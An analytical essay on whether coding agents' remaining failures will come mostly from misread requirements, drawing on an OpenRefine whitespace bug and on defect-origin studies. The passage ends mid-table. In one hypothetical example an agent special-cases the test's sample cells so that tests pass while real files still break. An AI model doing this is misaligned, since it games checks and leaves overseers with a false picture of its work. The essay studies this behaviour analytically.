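# Will better coding agents fail mainly by misreading requirements?

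## What separates a misread requirement from an implementation bug?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The program that gives the model tools, instructions and memory is called a scaffold, and Claude Code and Codex are two well-known examples. Someone gives the agent a request, often just a bug report in ordinary English, and the agent returns a patch, or set of changes to the code.

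A patch can be wrong because the agent understood the requirement but made a programming mistake, or because it misread the requirement and correctly built the wrong thing. As models get better at programming, the programming mistakes should become rarer, and misread requirements may then account for most of the remaining failures. Testing this means sorting failures by cause, which is difficult because the finished code often looks the same in both cases.

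### From a need to a program

Somebody turns a need into a written request, and a programmer or agent writes the program based on their understanding of that request. A requirement is anything the software must do or respect to meet the need, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is the written request, which may be one line or a formal document. A requirement that the request leaves unstated is an implicit requirement, and the agent has to recover it from the code, knowledge of the field, or the people involved.

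When the programmer is a language model, "understanding" here means only the interpretation of the request that the agent's plan, notes and edits are based on, to the extent that its record shows one.

Every step in this chain can introduce a fault, and the step from understanding to program can introduce two different ones.

| Step | Fault | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Need to request | Requirement defect | The written statement is ambiguous, incomplete, contradictory or wrong. |
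| Request to understanding | Misread requirement | The agent's understanding differs from what people asked for or meant, although the evidence at hand would have supported the right reading. |
| Understanding to program | Implementation bug | The agent understood what people wanted and wrote code that does not do it. |
| Understanding to program | Knowing deviation | The agent's own record shows that it had the right requirement and did something else, such as breaking a stated limit or special-casing a test. |

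"Requirement failure" is the umbrella term for failures that come from a requirement defect or a misread requirement.

Three more terms describe problems with the request itself. An ambiguous request allows two readings that lead to different programs. An omission is something the program must do, or a constraint it must meet, that the request doesn't mention. In a stakeholder conflict, people with a say in the software want things that no single program can deliver.

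### One request, four failures

OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up messy tables. A user starts by importing a file, and the program copies the data into a separate project, according to OpenRefine's *Starting a project*. It accepts formats including CSV and TSV, which are plain text with cells separated by commas (CSV) or tabs (TSV). Version 3.4 added an option to strip whitespace from cell values when importing either format, according to OpenRefine's *Changes for 3.4*. The option is called `trimStrings` in the code.

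Whether to trim whitespace on import depends on the data. Library Carpentry's *Importing data into OpenRefine* advises keeping the option on, since otherwise "English" and "English" with a trailing space count as different values. Data Carpentry's *Importing Data to OpenRefine* tells learners to leave it off, because one of the lesson's examples needs the leading spaces.

The bug affected people who had left the trimming option unticked. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that records what real requests left implicit, condenses the report to one sentence: "TSV import incorrectly removes boundary whitespace when trimStrings is disabled." This happened because Univocity, the parsing library that OpenRefine uses, removed leading and trailing spaces from TSV cells by default. The developers' fix adds two lines that switch this off, one for each end of the cell. The fix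 also had to leave CSV import unchanged, which the request didn't mention.

The four failures below are hypothetical examples of what each fault would look like on this request.

Suppose the person who filed the report has a column of languages in which leading spaces mark the levels of an indented list, so "English" sits a few spaces in, under "Germanic". The trailing spaces are accidental. This person needs to keep the leading spaces and remove the trailing ones, but writes "boundary whitespace", which means both. The agent then makes exactly the fix that the developers made, which keeps the spaces at both ends, so "English" again appears as two languages. This is a requirement defect. Nothing in the repository could have corrected it, because the trim option also applies to both ends of the cell.

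Now suppose the wording is right. The agent sees that the importer handles CSV and TSV with the same code, and concludes that importing should leave boundary spaces alone. It changes both formats so that cells always keep their spaces. This solves the problem for the person who complained, but a librarian who imports a CSV file with the trimming option on now gets untrimmed cells. The agent misread the requirement, even though evidence against its reading was available. The request mentions only TSV, and only the case where the option is off. The importer's test file also contains a case with the option on, in which `" data1 "` must become `"data1"` for both commas and tabs.

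An implementation bug could be as small as one word. Suppose the agent correctly plans to preserve whitespace at both ends of a cell, for TSV only. It writes the line that preserves leading whitespace, copies it, and forgets to change "Leading" to "Trailing" in the copy. A cell that holds `" data1 "` in the file is then read as `" data1"`. The patch fails immediately because the same test file has a case with the option off that requires both spaces to be kept.

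The same example becomes a knowing deviation if the agent has the correct plan but skips the work. The agent writes in its notes that the parser's settings cause the problem. Instead of changing them, it makes the importer recognise the three sample cells in the test and put their spaces back. The test passes, but every real TSV file still loses its whitespace.

A reviewer cannot always tell from the patch alone which of these happened. Suppose the agent that changed CSV import had written "CSV must stay as it is" in its notes, then edited the common code anyway because that was quicker. The patch would have been exactly the same, but the failure would have been a knowing deviation.

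The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 defines an error as an action that produces an incorrect result, a fault as the resulting defect in the software, and a failure as the program's resulting inability to do its job. *ReqEvolve* (2026), which presents a system that turns users' requests into software changes, applies these terms to the 31 of its 288 runs that failed. The researchers could find the fault by checking the code against the criterion it had failed. To identify the error, they had to examine system logs, prompts and the files the system had retrieved, and they describe even that step as forming a hypothesis. They traced five of the 31 failures to the system selecting the wrong files or leaving out ones the model needed. In such cases the model may never have seen the evidence for the right reading, so it is hard to say that the model misread the requirement, though perhaps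 fair to say that the system as a whole did.

### Why a program can pass its tests and still be wrong

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the need behind the specification. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 wording of the two as questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. NASA asks nearly the same two questions about the finished parts of its systems.

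Code can match its specification and still not solve the problem, because the specification is itself somebody's proposed solution. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, point out that this solution may fail to achieve its goals, and that people make mistakes when they write specifications. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification, and useful if it meets its actual goals. The patch that kept the trailing debris was dependable in this sense. It matched the request exactly, so comparing the code with the request would not have revealed a problem.

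In their account, "specification" and "implementation" are also roles that documents play, so a design can first be checked itself and later be the standard for checking the code. This matters for agents because an agent that writes a plan, then the code, then tests based on the plan has checked its code against its own understanding. If it misread the requirements, the code and the test oracle (whatever decides whether a program's output counts as right) contain the same mistake, and the tests pass.

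Validation has no equally mechanical procedure. Pezzè and Young hold that it necessarily involves human judgment, with room for misunderstanding and disagreement. In *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, Bergstra (2012) describes how the two kinds of checking can alternate. Developers first test the program against the requirements, then assume the program is correct and use it as a prototype to evaluate the requirements. Some failures from the first round turn out to be what he calls phantom failures, which call for changing the requirements rather than the code.

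### Where the boundaries blur

Real defects don't always fit the four definitions neatly, as a missing condition in an IF statement shows. In *Towards a better understanding of testing if conditionals*, Nath, Merkel and colleagues (2012) examined the code changes developers made to fix faults in seven open-source programs. The most common repair to an IF condition changed a single sub-condition, and the next most common added a missing one. In one of their examples, the original code reacted to any click on a certain part of the window. The repair added the clause `evt.getClickCount() == 2`, so that the code reacts only to a double click.

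The programmer may have known that it should be a double click and forgotten to check, which would be an implementation bug. Or perhaps nobody mentioned double clicks until a user complained, which would make it an omitted requirement. The same clause repairs both. Nath and colleagues classified the changes automatically, by comparing the structure of the code before and after, so their method could not have distinguished the two cases, and they did not try to. This sort of bug is not rare. In an earlier count that they cite, also of seven open-source programs, changes to IF conditions made up 5.6 to 18.6 percent of the repair patterns the count could identify.

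The same confusion arises with language models, but experimenters can study it by deliberately removing information from a task. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports a programming task about a stack of cards whose original text states that the stack always holds at least one card. The model wrote correct code when given that text. When the sentence was deleted, the model did not identify the gap or ask about it, and its program failed with a runtime error. Someone who saw only the crash would classify it as an ordinary bug.

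Requirements can also appear after the fact. Bergstra's example is the year 2000 problem. The designers of many old programs never meant them to run past 1999 without substantial changes, and the programs did what their designers intended. Decades of use led people to expect more, and when the date approached, everybody spoke of program faults. Bergstra thinks this was unfair to the designers. More broadly, he argues that a program can be faulty only relative to a specification, which people regularly leave implicit. Anyone labeling a defect must therefore first decide what the program was supposed to do, and careful people can disagree about that.

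### Bad requests and bad readings

People often describe the failures that would remain if agents programmed better as "faithfully implementing a wrong understanding." The phrase covers two situations. In one, the agent correctly understood a bad request. In the other, the request and the code together contained enough information to get the requirement right, but the agent got it wrong.

Defect statistics often group misread requirements with requirements that were themselves incomplete or wrong. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of defects in industrial software, sorts their origins into eighteen categories, and its category for requirements analysis covers any "misunderstood, incomplete, or incorrectly specified requirement". This grouping helps a company see which phase of its work to improve, but it is little help in judging whether a better reader would have avoided the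 defect.

A bad request and a misreading of an adequate one need different remedies. A bad request has to be fixed by going back to the people who want the software, for example by having the agent ask a question, the customer try a prototype, or an analyst rewrite the text. A model that reads more carefully will only carry out the wrong instruction more exactly, unless its careful reading leads it to ask. If the agent misread an adequate request, rewriting the request does little. The agent or its scaffold has to change, for instance through a better model, a fuller search of the repository, or a step in which the agent restates the task before editing the code.

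Implicit requirements fall between the two. The OpenRefine report didn't mention CSV, so by a strict standard it was incomplete. But it named only TSV, and the code and its tests were available to read. By the definitions used here, an agent that breaks CSV import has misread the requirement, though the omission made that easier to do. A stricter judge of requests might classify the failure as a requirement defect, and a study's result can depend on that choice.

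### Shares and rates

"Will better coding agents fail mainly by misreading requirements?" can refer to either the fraction of all failures that have a given cause (the share) or the number of failures with that cause per task (the rate). If an agent attempts *N* tasks and fails *F* of them, *R* because of a requirement failure, the share is *R/F* and the rate is *R/N*.

Requirement failures can make up a larger share of an agent's failures even as they become less frequent. Suppose a hypothetical agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 400: 300 through implementation bugs, 80 through requirement failures and 20 through knowing deviations. Requirement failures are 20 percent of its failures and occur in 8 of every 100 tasks. Its successor attempts the same tasks and fails only 120: 40 through bugs, 65 through requirement failures and 15 through knowing deviations. Requirement failures are now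 the majority, at 54 percent, but their rate has dropped to 6.5 per 100 tasks.

So there are two questions. As implementation bugs become rarer, do requirement failures come to make up more than half of all failures? And does the number of requirement failures per task fall, hold steady or rise? Both questions can also be asked about misread requirements alone, leaving out defective requests. This is the literal sense of "misreading", and the answer can differ. If 40 of the successor's 65 requirement failures began with a defective request, misreadings account for 25 of its 120 failures, about a fifth.

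## Where did defects originate in software written by people?

Whether requirement failures come to dominate as agents improve depends partly on how common they were in code written by people. Published estimates of their share of defects range from about 5 to about 60 percent. Much of the gap comes from differences in counting, and the most quoted high figure is very hard to trace to any data. But there is good evidence that requirements are a leading cause of errors that could endanger a system.

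These studies sort defects by origin, the stage of work in which somebody made the mistake. Besides requirements and coding, the stages usually include design, in which developers decide how to divide the program into parts and how the parts will work together.

### What the fault reports show

Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, studied errors that had escaped all the early checks in two military aircraft systems already in use. One system had about half a million instructions and up to 150 programmers, the other about 100,000 instructions and 30 programmers. Glass read the handwritten reports on the 100 most recent errors from each, which described the symptom, the cause and the correction. He left out hardware problems and users' requests for changes. He made up his categories as he went along, and one error could belong to several.

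Of the 200 errors, 60 were omitted logic, meaning that necessary code was missing. Only 11, or 5.5 percent, involved inadequate requirements, which Glass defined as a specification with too little detail to establish the desired solution. He thought the main problem was complexity. Programmers had lost track of how the parts of a large program affected each other, and one gave the cause as "insufficient brain power applied during design".

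"Omitted logic" describes what was missing from the code, though, not why it was missing. In one of Glass's examples, the program did not account for the connection between a validity check and an index for scheduling a disk. He remarks that this would also be a requirements error if the requirements had not mentioned the connection. If all 60 omissions came from gaps in the specification, and none were among the 11 requirements errors, requirements would account for 71 of the 200 errors, or 36 percent. Nothing in the paper suggests that the true figure was so high. But the report form had boxes for "coding error" and "design error" and none for requirements, so 5.5 percent may well be too low.

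Ten of the 11 requirements errors came from the larger project. The two projects also seem to have had different rules for filing reports. The smaller one reported 11 errors in comments (programmers' explanatory notes in the code) and 11 in patches (here, temporary changes to the machine code). The larger one reported neither kind, and Glass presumed that it did not allow patches and did not file reports about comments.

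Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, had a much larger sample, whose exact size AT&T kept confidential. They studied one routine release of a system with at least a million lines of C code, 15 to 20 percent of which was new in that release. Each problem found in testing led to a modification request. After the release, Perry and Stieg asked the people responsible for these requests where each problem had originated, and received answers for about 68 percent of the requests.

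Requirements accounted for 4.9 percent of all requests, design for 10.6 percent and coding for 18.2 percent. Most of the others had little to do with mistakes in writing the program. The test environment caused 19.1 percent, 13.9 percent were duplicates, and 15.9 percent were "no problems", in which a user had misunderstood how the system was supposed to work. The requirements share of programming defects is therefore 14.5 percent rather than 4.9 percent, if one counts only requirements, design and coding.

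### The causes behind design and coding faults

A bad requirement can still cause a fault made during coding. Perry and Stieg therefore ran a second survey, on design and coding faults only, which asked for the underlying cause of each fault and how long it took to repair. To compare the causes, they counted each repair as 1, 3, 15 or 30 days, depending on which of four time ranges it was in, so a score of 500 means an average of about five days.

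| Underlying cause | Share of design and coding faults | Effort score |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or omitted design | 25.2% | 653 |
| None given | 20.5% | 412 |
| Lack of knowledge | 17.8% | 525 |
| Ambiguous design | 9.8% | 464 |
| Earlier incorrect fix | 7.3% | 544 |
| Submitted under duress | 6.8% | 564 |
| Incomplete or omitted requirements | 5.4% | 698 |
| Other | 4.1% | 340 |
| Ambiguous requirements | 2.0% | 940 |
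| Incorrect modification | 1.1% | 588 |

Requirements caused 7.4 percent of these faults. If the answers to the two surveys can be combined, adding those faults to the ones that respondents had already attributed to the requirements stage raises the requirements share from 14.5 to about 21 percent.

Faults caused by ambiguous requirements took the most effort to fix, at an average of more than nine days. Their row in the original table contains a misprint. The printed percentages for the four ranges (25, 30, 24 and 6) add up to only 85 and would give a score of 655. The last two match those in the row for incomplete requirements, so somebody probably copied them by mistake. Replacing them with 35 and 10 gives a total of 100 and exactly the printed score of 940, which suggests that the score is right. Even with 655, ambiguous and incomplete requirements would still have the two highest scores,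 though narrowly.

But these faults were rare. Requirements accounted for 7.4 percent of design and coding faults, and only modestly more of the repair work, about 10 percent, when every cause is weighted by its effort score.

"Submitted under duress" meant that the programmer handed in a solution "knowing that it was incorrect", generally because of the schedule. A knowing deviation by a coding agent is similar. In this survey, this cause was nearly as common as all the requirements causes together, and the faults it produced were the hardest to find.

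### Errors that could endanger a spacecraft

Unlike these two studies, Lutz (1993) separated dangerous errors from harmless ones in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*. She examined 387 errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and classified 209 as safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

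Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely. About half of the safety-related faults (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo) were what she called behavioural, meaning that a function was present but did not do what the requirements called for. Others were operations left out, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or wrong values in conditions and limits. The rest were interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with another part of the system.

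Failing to recognise or understand the requirements was the most common human mistake behind all the kinds of fault except interface faults. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between the software developers and the systems engineers. Some developers, for example, had no documentation of how the hardware behaved.

Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a missing requirement. Safety-related functional faults were more than twice as likely as other functional faults to involve imprecise or unsystematic specifications. Errors that were not safety-related more often originated in the design stage.

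A missing requirement probably does more damage at the boundary between components, because the programmer writing one component can't see what another depends on. This fits Perry and Stieg's data, in which about 80 percent of the faults caused by incomplete or omitted requirements involved something outside the module the programmer was working on, compared with 49 percent of design and coding faults in general.

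Lutz's sample covers only two spacecraft, and engineers found all of these errors before launch. A count made before launch also leaves out requirements that nobody has thought of yet. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that spacecraft engineers continue to discover such requirements after deployment.

### Claims that half of all defects come from requirements

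Other published figures are far higher. In *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development*, Suma and Nair (2012) state that the requirements phase contains 50 to 60 percent of all defects, design 15 to 30 percent and implementation 10 to 20 percent. Their supporting table of six projects lists 1,075 defects for the requirements phase, 468 for design and 279 for implementation.

The table gives reason for caution, because the published percentages match its counts only if each project had exactly ten more defects that the table doesn't list. Suma and Nair attribute these ten to bad repairs, but they seem to have assumed the number rather than counted it, since it is hard to believe that bad repairs produced exactly ten defects both in a project with 48 others and in one with 655.

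It is also unclear what counted as a requirements defect in these projects. The table gives separate inspection and testing times for each phase, so it seems to record the defects people found in that phase's work, including mistakes in the requirements documents themselves. Inspectors found 54 percent of the requirements defects, some of which may have been corrected on paper before anybody wrote the code. Suma and Nair classed 37 percent of the requirements defects as "trivial", which they define as cosmetic. Inspection alone does not explain the high share of requirements defects, because they still make up 59 percent of the defects that remain after excluding everything inspectors found in all three phases.

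People have since repeated the claim without these details. The university course slides *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* take it from a 2014 paper that cites Suma and Nair along with another study, and conclude that "we are doing a lousy job of knowing what we want." They also quote Tom Gilb's 1988 statement that about 60 percent of defects exist by design time, but that figure covers design as well as requirements.

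The more famous number is the 56 percent of bugs that originate in requirements. It usually appears with 27 percent for design, 7 percent for code and 10 percent for everything else. Bender (2003), in *Improving Requirements Through Testing*, presents these numbers next to a second chart, in which requirements bugs take 82 percent of the repair effort and coding bugs only 1 percent. Bender credits James Martin, a well-known writer on computing. Tockey (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, a message to a system safety mailing list, cites the same percentages from a 2003 magazine article by Gary Mogyorodi. He explains that the last 10 percent are defects in things like test cases and project plans.

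Other citations lead back to the consultant Tom DeMarco. A paper from IBM takes the 56 percent figure from Tavolato and Vincena, who were quoting DeMarco. A software company's blog post, *The $2.4 Trillion Problem*, attributes the same number to "IBM research", although IBM was only repeating it. A textbook chapter, Packt's *The Importance of the Requirements Stage*, attributes its chart of where errors occur to statistics DeMarco obtained, and cites a 1978 work.

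The earliest source these references lead to is therefore DeMarco in the late 1970s, and what he measured remains unclear. In *OpenSSL Bug*, another discussion on the mailing list, a defender of the percentages admits not knowing what kinds of projects the data came from. Laurent Bossavit's book about folklore in software engineering, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, has a chapter called "For some value of 56", with a section titled "Sample size of one". The section title suggests that the most quoted statistic on the subject describes a single project.

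A high share is possible. The IBM paper also cites a study by Sheldon of a US Air Force project, in which requirements accounted for 41 percent of the errors and logic design for 28 percent. Those figures at least come from a known project. The 56 percent figure may also be accurate for its source, wherever that was, but there is no good reason to apply it to software in general.

### Why troubled projects are weak evidence about defects

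People who argue that requirements are the main problem in software often cite the CHAOS report, which the Standish Group, a research and consulting firm, published in 1994. Burkin (2023) summarises the report and its critics in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*. Standish surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. Only 16.2 percent of projects finished on time, on budget and with all the planned features. Another 52.7 percent finished late, over budget and with fewer features, and organisations cancelled the remaining 31.1 percent.

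The executives most often blamed a lack of user input and incomplete or changing requirements. But they were explaining why projects had gone badly, not tracing individual defects. A project may run late because the customer changed its mind halfway through, even though the finished program has no requirements defect. A project can also finish on time and on budget but deliver a program that does the wrong thing.

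The survey has problems even as evidence about projects. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold argued that it probably attracted too many troubled projects because of how it chose and questioned respondents. Eveleens and Verhoef objected that its definition of success mostly measures how well people had estimated the cost, time and features at the start. Burkin considers the exact percentages unreliable but thinks the general finding is still right, partly because a later survey of 228 companies also found incomplete or hidden requirements among the most common problems. It is therefore reasonable to believe that problems with requirements often get projects into trouble, but this evidence doesn't show what fraction of bugs they cause.

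### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer.

| Study | What the researchers counted | When the defects came to light | Who decided the cause | Result for requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Recent errors in two aircraft systems | After the software was in use | One researcher, from written reports | 5.5% of errors, with overlapping categories |
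| Perry and Stieg | Modification requests for one release | Mostly during testing | The people responsible for each request, from memory | 4.9% of requests, or 14.5% of requirements, design and coding faults |
| Lutz | Safety-related errors on two spacecraft | During integration and system testing | One researcher, in three steps | The most common cause of all but interface faults |
| Suma and Nair | Defects in each phase of six projects | Apparently in every phase, from requirements onward | Not stated | 52 to 59% of defects |

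Perhaps the most important difference is how far back people look when they assign a cause. The participants in *OpenSSL Bug* discussed a missing check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a value was within the permitted range. One participant insisted that this was a requirements or design defect, because an explicit requirement would have called for the check, but added that a sensible developer would have seen the need for it anyway, which makes it sound like a programming mistake. Glass would probably have classified the bug as omitted logic. Lutz would have recorded an omitted operation and then asked whether the requirements had mentioned the check.

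Perry and Stieg's data can likewise produce very different requirements shares for the same software, depending on which faults are counted. The share was 14.5 percent when they asked only about the stage of origin, and becomes about 21 percent after adding design and coding faults with a requirements cause. But a programmer who receives a design document has to treat it as a specification, much as Pezzè and Young suggest when they describe specification and implementation as roles a document can play. If incomplete, omitted and ambiguous designs also count as faulty specifications, the share rises to about 51 percent, which is within Suma and Nair's range.

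Defect counts also depend on when recording begins. Perry and Stieg's tracking system recorded problems only from testing onward, and developers resolved earlier ones informally. If a programmer asked a systems engineer what a requirement meant and got a clear answer, the misunderstanding never entered the data. Counts that cover reviews of the requirements documents include more of these early problems. Counts that begin with testing are a better guide to how finished programs fail, but they include only the problems that remained after people had talked to each other. An agent that works from a request without asking anybody might leave more problems.

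The people who assigned the causes also had limited information. Perry and Stieg's respondents answered between one and nine months after fixing the problem, and nobody was allowed to check their answers. They often had to judge whether a fault lay in their own work or in a document from another department. Sometimes nobody looks for the earlier cause. Leveson, an MIT professor who examined spacecraft accidents, found that the investigators behind several official reports implicated the software but never examined how people had developed it.

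The share of defects attributed to requirements can depend on what counts as a defect. Glass left out change requests, for good reason, but a user who receives exactly what the specification describes and finds it useless may well file one. Opinions differ even about famous cases. In *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021), Capers Jones, who puts requirements errors at about 20 percent of all defects, attributes the year 2000 problem to an explicit but dangerous requirement, but Bergstra thought it unfair to call the old programs faulty at all.

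The share of defects that come from requirements also depends on how many other defects there are. When Tockey cited the 56 percent, Bennett had a different figure, 44 percent, from a booklet by the UK Health and Safety Executive. Derek Jones, another participant, saw no reason to expect such percentages to fall within a narrow range. He pointed out that two projects could have the same number of requirements defects but very different shares, because they had different numbers of coding defects.

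### Are requirements defects more severe?

Whether requirements defects are more severe than others depends on what "severe" means. Lutz's results are strong evidence that requirements matter more among errors that could endanger a spacecraft. But in Suma and Nair's table, defects from the requirements phase were somewhat milder than the others. About 22 percent of them were in the two most serious classes, which cover defects that stop the development team or cause crashes and data loss, compared with 29 percent of implementation defects. Given the doubts about that table, this difference shouldn't carry much weight. It does show, though, that a count which includes many small mistakes in documents can contain plenty of requirements defects that hardly matter.

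Repair effort is another measure of severity, and the evidence on it is mixed. Bender's charts imply that a requirements bug takes about ten times as much effort to fix as a coding bug. Perry and Stieg found a smaller gap between causes, with the hardest to fix taking less than three times as much effort as the easiest. However, they did not collect repair times for faults that began in the requirements stage.

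Requirements faults might also be expensive because people find them late. According to Burkin, Boehm and Basili held that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. But Menzies and colleagues later analysed 171 projects and found that issues fixed late mostly did not take significantly longer to resolve.

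### What range do the data support?

A reasonable estimate is that 5 to 20 percent of the defects people find from testing onward come from requirements. Glass's result is at the bottom of this range, and Capers Jones's 20 percent is at the top. Perry and Stieg's figure is 14.5 percent, or 21 percent if underlying causes are included. Some projects will fall far outside the range, as the Air Force project with 41 percent apparently did. Shares above half seem to depend on a broad definition of a requirements defect, a count that includes defects in the documents, or data that nobody can now examine.

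The 21 percent is probably a more useful comparison for coding agents than the 51 percent. An agent often does both the design and the coding, so a gap in the design would usually be its own mistake rather than a fault in the request.

The evidence for severe errors is much thinner. Requirements are probably the largest single source of dangerous errors. Lutz's findings are consistent with a share between a third and two thirds, but that range is a rough judgement based on two spacecraft. If "severe" means expensive to repair rather than dangerous, Perry and Stieg's data support only a modest increase over the share of all defects that come from requirements.

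These figures cover requirement failures in general, so they give very little information about misreading. Perry and Stieg's questionnaire listed incomplete or ambiguous requirements as a cause, but had no option for a clear requirement that the programmer had misunderstood. A programmer who had misunderstood one might have chosen "lack of knowledge" or given no cause. Glass's category covers only inadequate specifications. Lutz did include misunderstood requirements, but nearly half of the safety-related errors in that group involved missing requirements. We therefore know little about how often human programmers misread an adequate specification.

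## How do ambiguity, omission and conflict lead to wrong programs?

Defect counts show roughly how often requirements cause problems, but not how those problems start. A request may have several possible meanings, leave something out, or make demands that no single program can satisfy. An agent that reads requirements better can resolve many ambiguities and fill in some omissions without help. Other omissions involve facts that only one person knows, or that nobody knows yet. A real conflict between people has to go to someone with the authority to decide.

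### What practitioners complain about

NaPiRE is a series of international surveys about finding out and writing down what software should do. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses the 2014–15 round, which 228 organisations in 10 countries completed. One person usually answered for each organisation and chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21.

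Omission came first, with 48 percent choosing incomplete or hidden requirements. A third chose requirements that were too abstract and allowed various interpretations, which is close to ambiguity. Only 19 percent chose inconsistent requirements, the closest option to conflict. The list had no option for disagreement between stakeholders, so the true figure for conflict may be higher.

Two other common answers were poor communication with the customer (41 percent) and goals that change during the project (33 percent). About half of the people who chose either one said it had been a major cause of project failure, compared with 34 to 39 percent for the three faults in the requirements. Like the answers behind the CHAOS report, these are opinions about projects rather than counts of bugs.

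The respondents also described the causes in their own words. The most common were lack of time (18 percent), lack of experience among the people handling the requirements (18 percent) and weak qualifications (14 percent). A good coding agent might not have these problems. But 9 percent blamed customers who did not know what they wanted, and another 9 percent blamed changing business needs. Both would affect an agent just as much.

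*Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (Mafra, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2016) bases its advice on the same answers. To prevent incomplete requirements, it recommends that large companies working in short cycles meet the customer regularly and get feedback early. It offers no specific advice on causes that lie with the customer, because removing those would mean changing how the customer works.

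### Ambiguity

Suppose somebody asks an agent to archive accounts after 30 days of inactivity. The request leaves open whether reading a message counts as activity. If the code already has a function that checks whether an account is active, the agent can find and use it. If not, the agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking the right person one question.

*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) lists four levels of context that can determine how people read a requirement: the neighbouring requirements, the rest of the document, the reader's knowledge of the field, and common sense. An agent can search the first two more thoroughly than most people would, and a large model has a lot of general knowledge. The agent is more likely to lack local knowledge, such as what a particular company means by "active".

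A reader who doesn't notice that a requirement needs clarifying has no reason to look for more evidence or ask a question. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, describe "unrecognized disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. They cite the consultant Don Gause, who ranked it among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

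Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) give the example of a requirement to shut off pumps if the water level stays above a limit for more than four seconds. The level varies, so the requirement could refer to the average level over those four seconds, the lowest level, or either of two other measures. The engineers didn't notice the ambiguity and assumed the lowest level. In a tank with large waves, the level can repeatedly dip below the limit, so the pumps keep running even when the tank is dangerously full.

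Developers can misread a requirement because of a single familiar word. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, describes a spacecraft on which "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening or removing it. Ordinary grammar can also be ambiguous. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) asked 104 people who work with requirements to interpret 12 conditional clauses, and found that they disagreed on the meaning. For example, "If the payment fails, email the customer" doesn't specify whether the customer should also get an email when the payment succeeds.

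A more capable reader would probably notice more of these cases. Someone who knows about waves in water tanks can think of the second reading of the pump requirement, and a model with broad knowledge may know more about tanks than the average programmer. But a stricter reading is not always better. Berry and colleagues point out that "I only saw one movie today", taken strictly, means that the speaker saw the film but did not hear it. Two people understand each other if they both follow the rule about where to put "only" or both ignore it. Misunderstandings are more likely when one follows it and the other doesn't, so a good reader also has to judge how the writer uses words.

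An agent can look for unnoticed ambiguity by interpreting the same text several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests this on 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. A model translated each requirement into formal logic five times, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, found that the versions disagreed for 12 requirements. After the system used these disagreements to clarify the wording, the versions agreed for all 64.

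This is a useful warning, but the translations can agree and still be wrong. If a model assumed the lowest water level all five times, the solver would find no disagreement. Likewise, even if the clarified wording has only one reading, that reading may not be the one the hospital needs.

People also discuss requirements with each other, a safeguard that an agent working alone lacks. Ribeiro (2016) notes that repeated inspections and discussions seem to resolve ambiguity in practice, although they may miss the kinds that readers resolve subconsciously. This may be partly why the total damage from ambiguity is unclear. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010) notes that people often blame ambiguous requirements for failed projects but have little data to support this.

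### Omission

An ambiguous sentence contains the words that cause the problem, but text that omits a requirement may look complete, so the reader needs some other reason to suspect a gap.

*A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* (Walia and Carver, 2009) draws on 149 papers from software engineering and psychology to sort the human errors behind faulty requirements into 14 classes. Six concern people, such as poor communication or ignorance of the field. Five concern the process, such as a bad method for collecting requirements, and three concern the writing of the document. The review does not show how often these errors occur.

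One of their examples is a system for a company that buys loans from banks and resells them in bundles. The requirements don't state what should happen if several transactions request the same loan before the system has updated its records. A competent programmer could fill this gap alone, because this is a well-known problem in systems where several people change the same data.

In another example, a bank lender wanted the system to handle adjustable-rate loans, but nobody had involved the lender in writing the requirements, which covered only fixed-rate loans. An agent could not learn what the lender wanted from reading the requirements, however carefully. An agent that knew about lending might think to ask about adjustable-rate loans, but a person would still have to answer.

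Gaps can also come in groups. If two requirements both lack information about the same function, their writers may not have understood it and may have left more gaps nearby. Walia and Carver tested this idea with students, who inspected a requirements document, identified the human errors behind the faults they found, and then inspected it again. They found significantly more faults the second time than a control group that just inspected the document twice. An agent could use the same method, treating one gap as a reason to search for others.

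#### Requirements that appear after launch

Some requirements are missing because nobody has thought of them yet. Lutz and Mikulski's studies of spacecraft are good evidence about these, because operators report any behaviour that surprises them, even if the software turns out to be working correctly. Lutz and Mikulski examined 463 reports from testing the two Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. They found four ways projects discovered something about the requirements and dealt with it.

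| What the project discovered | What it changed | Reports from testing | Critical reports from flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new requirement | The software | 46 | 11 |
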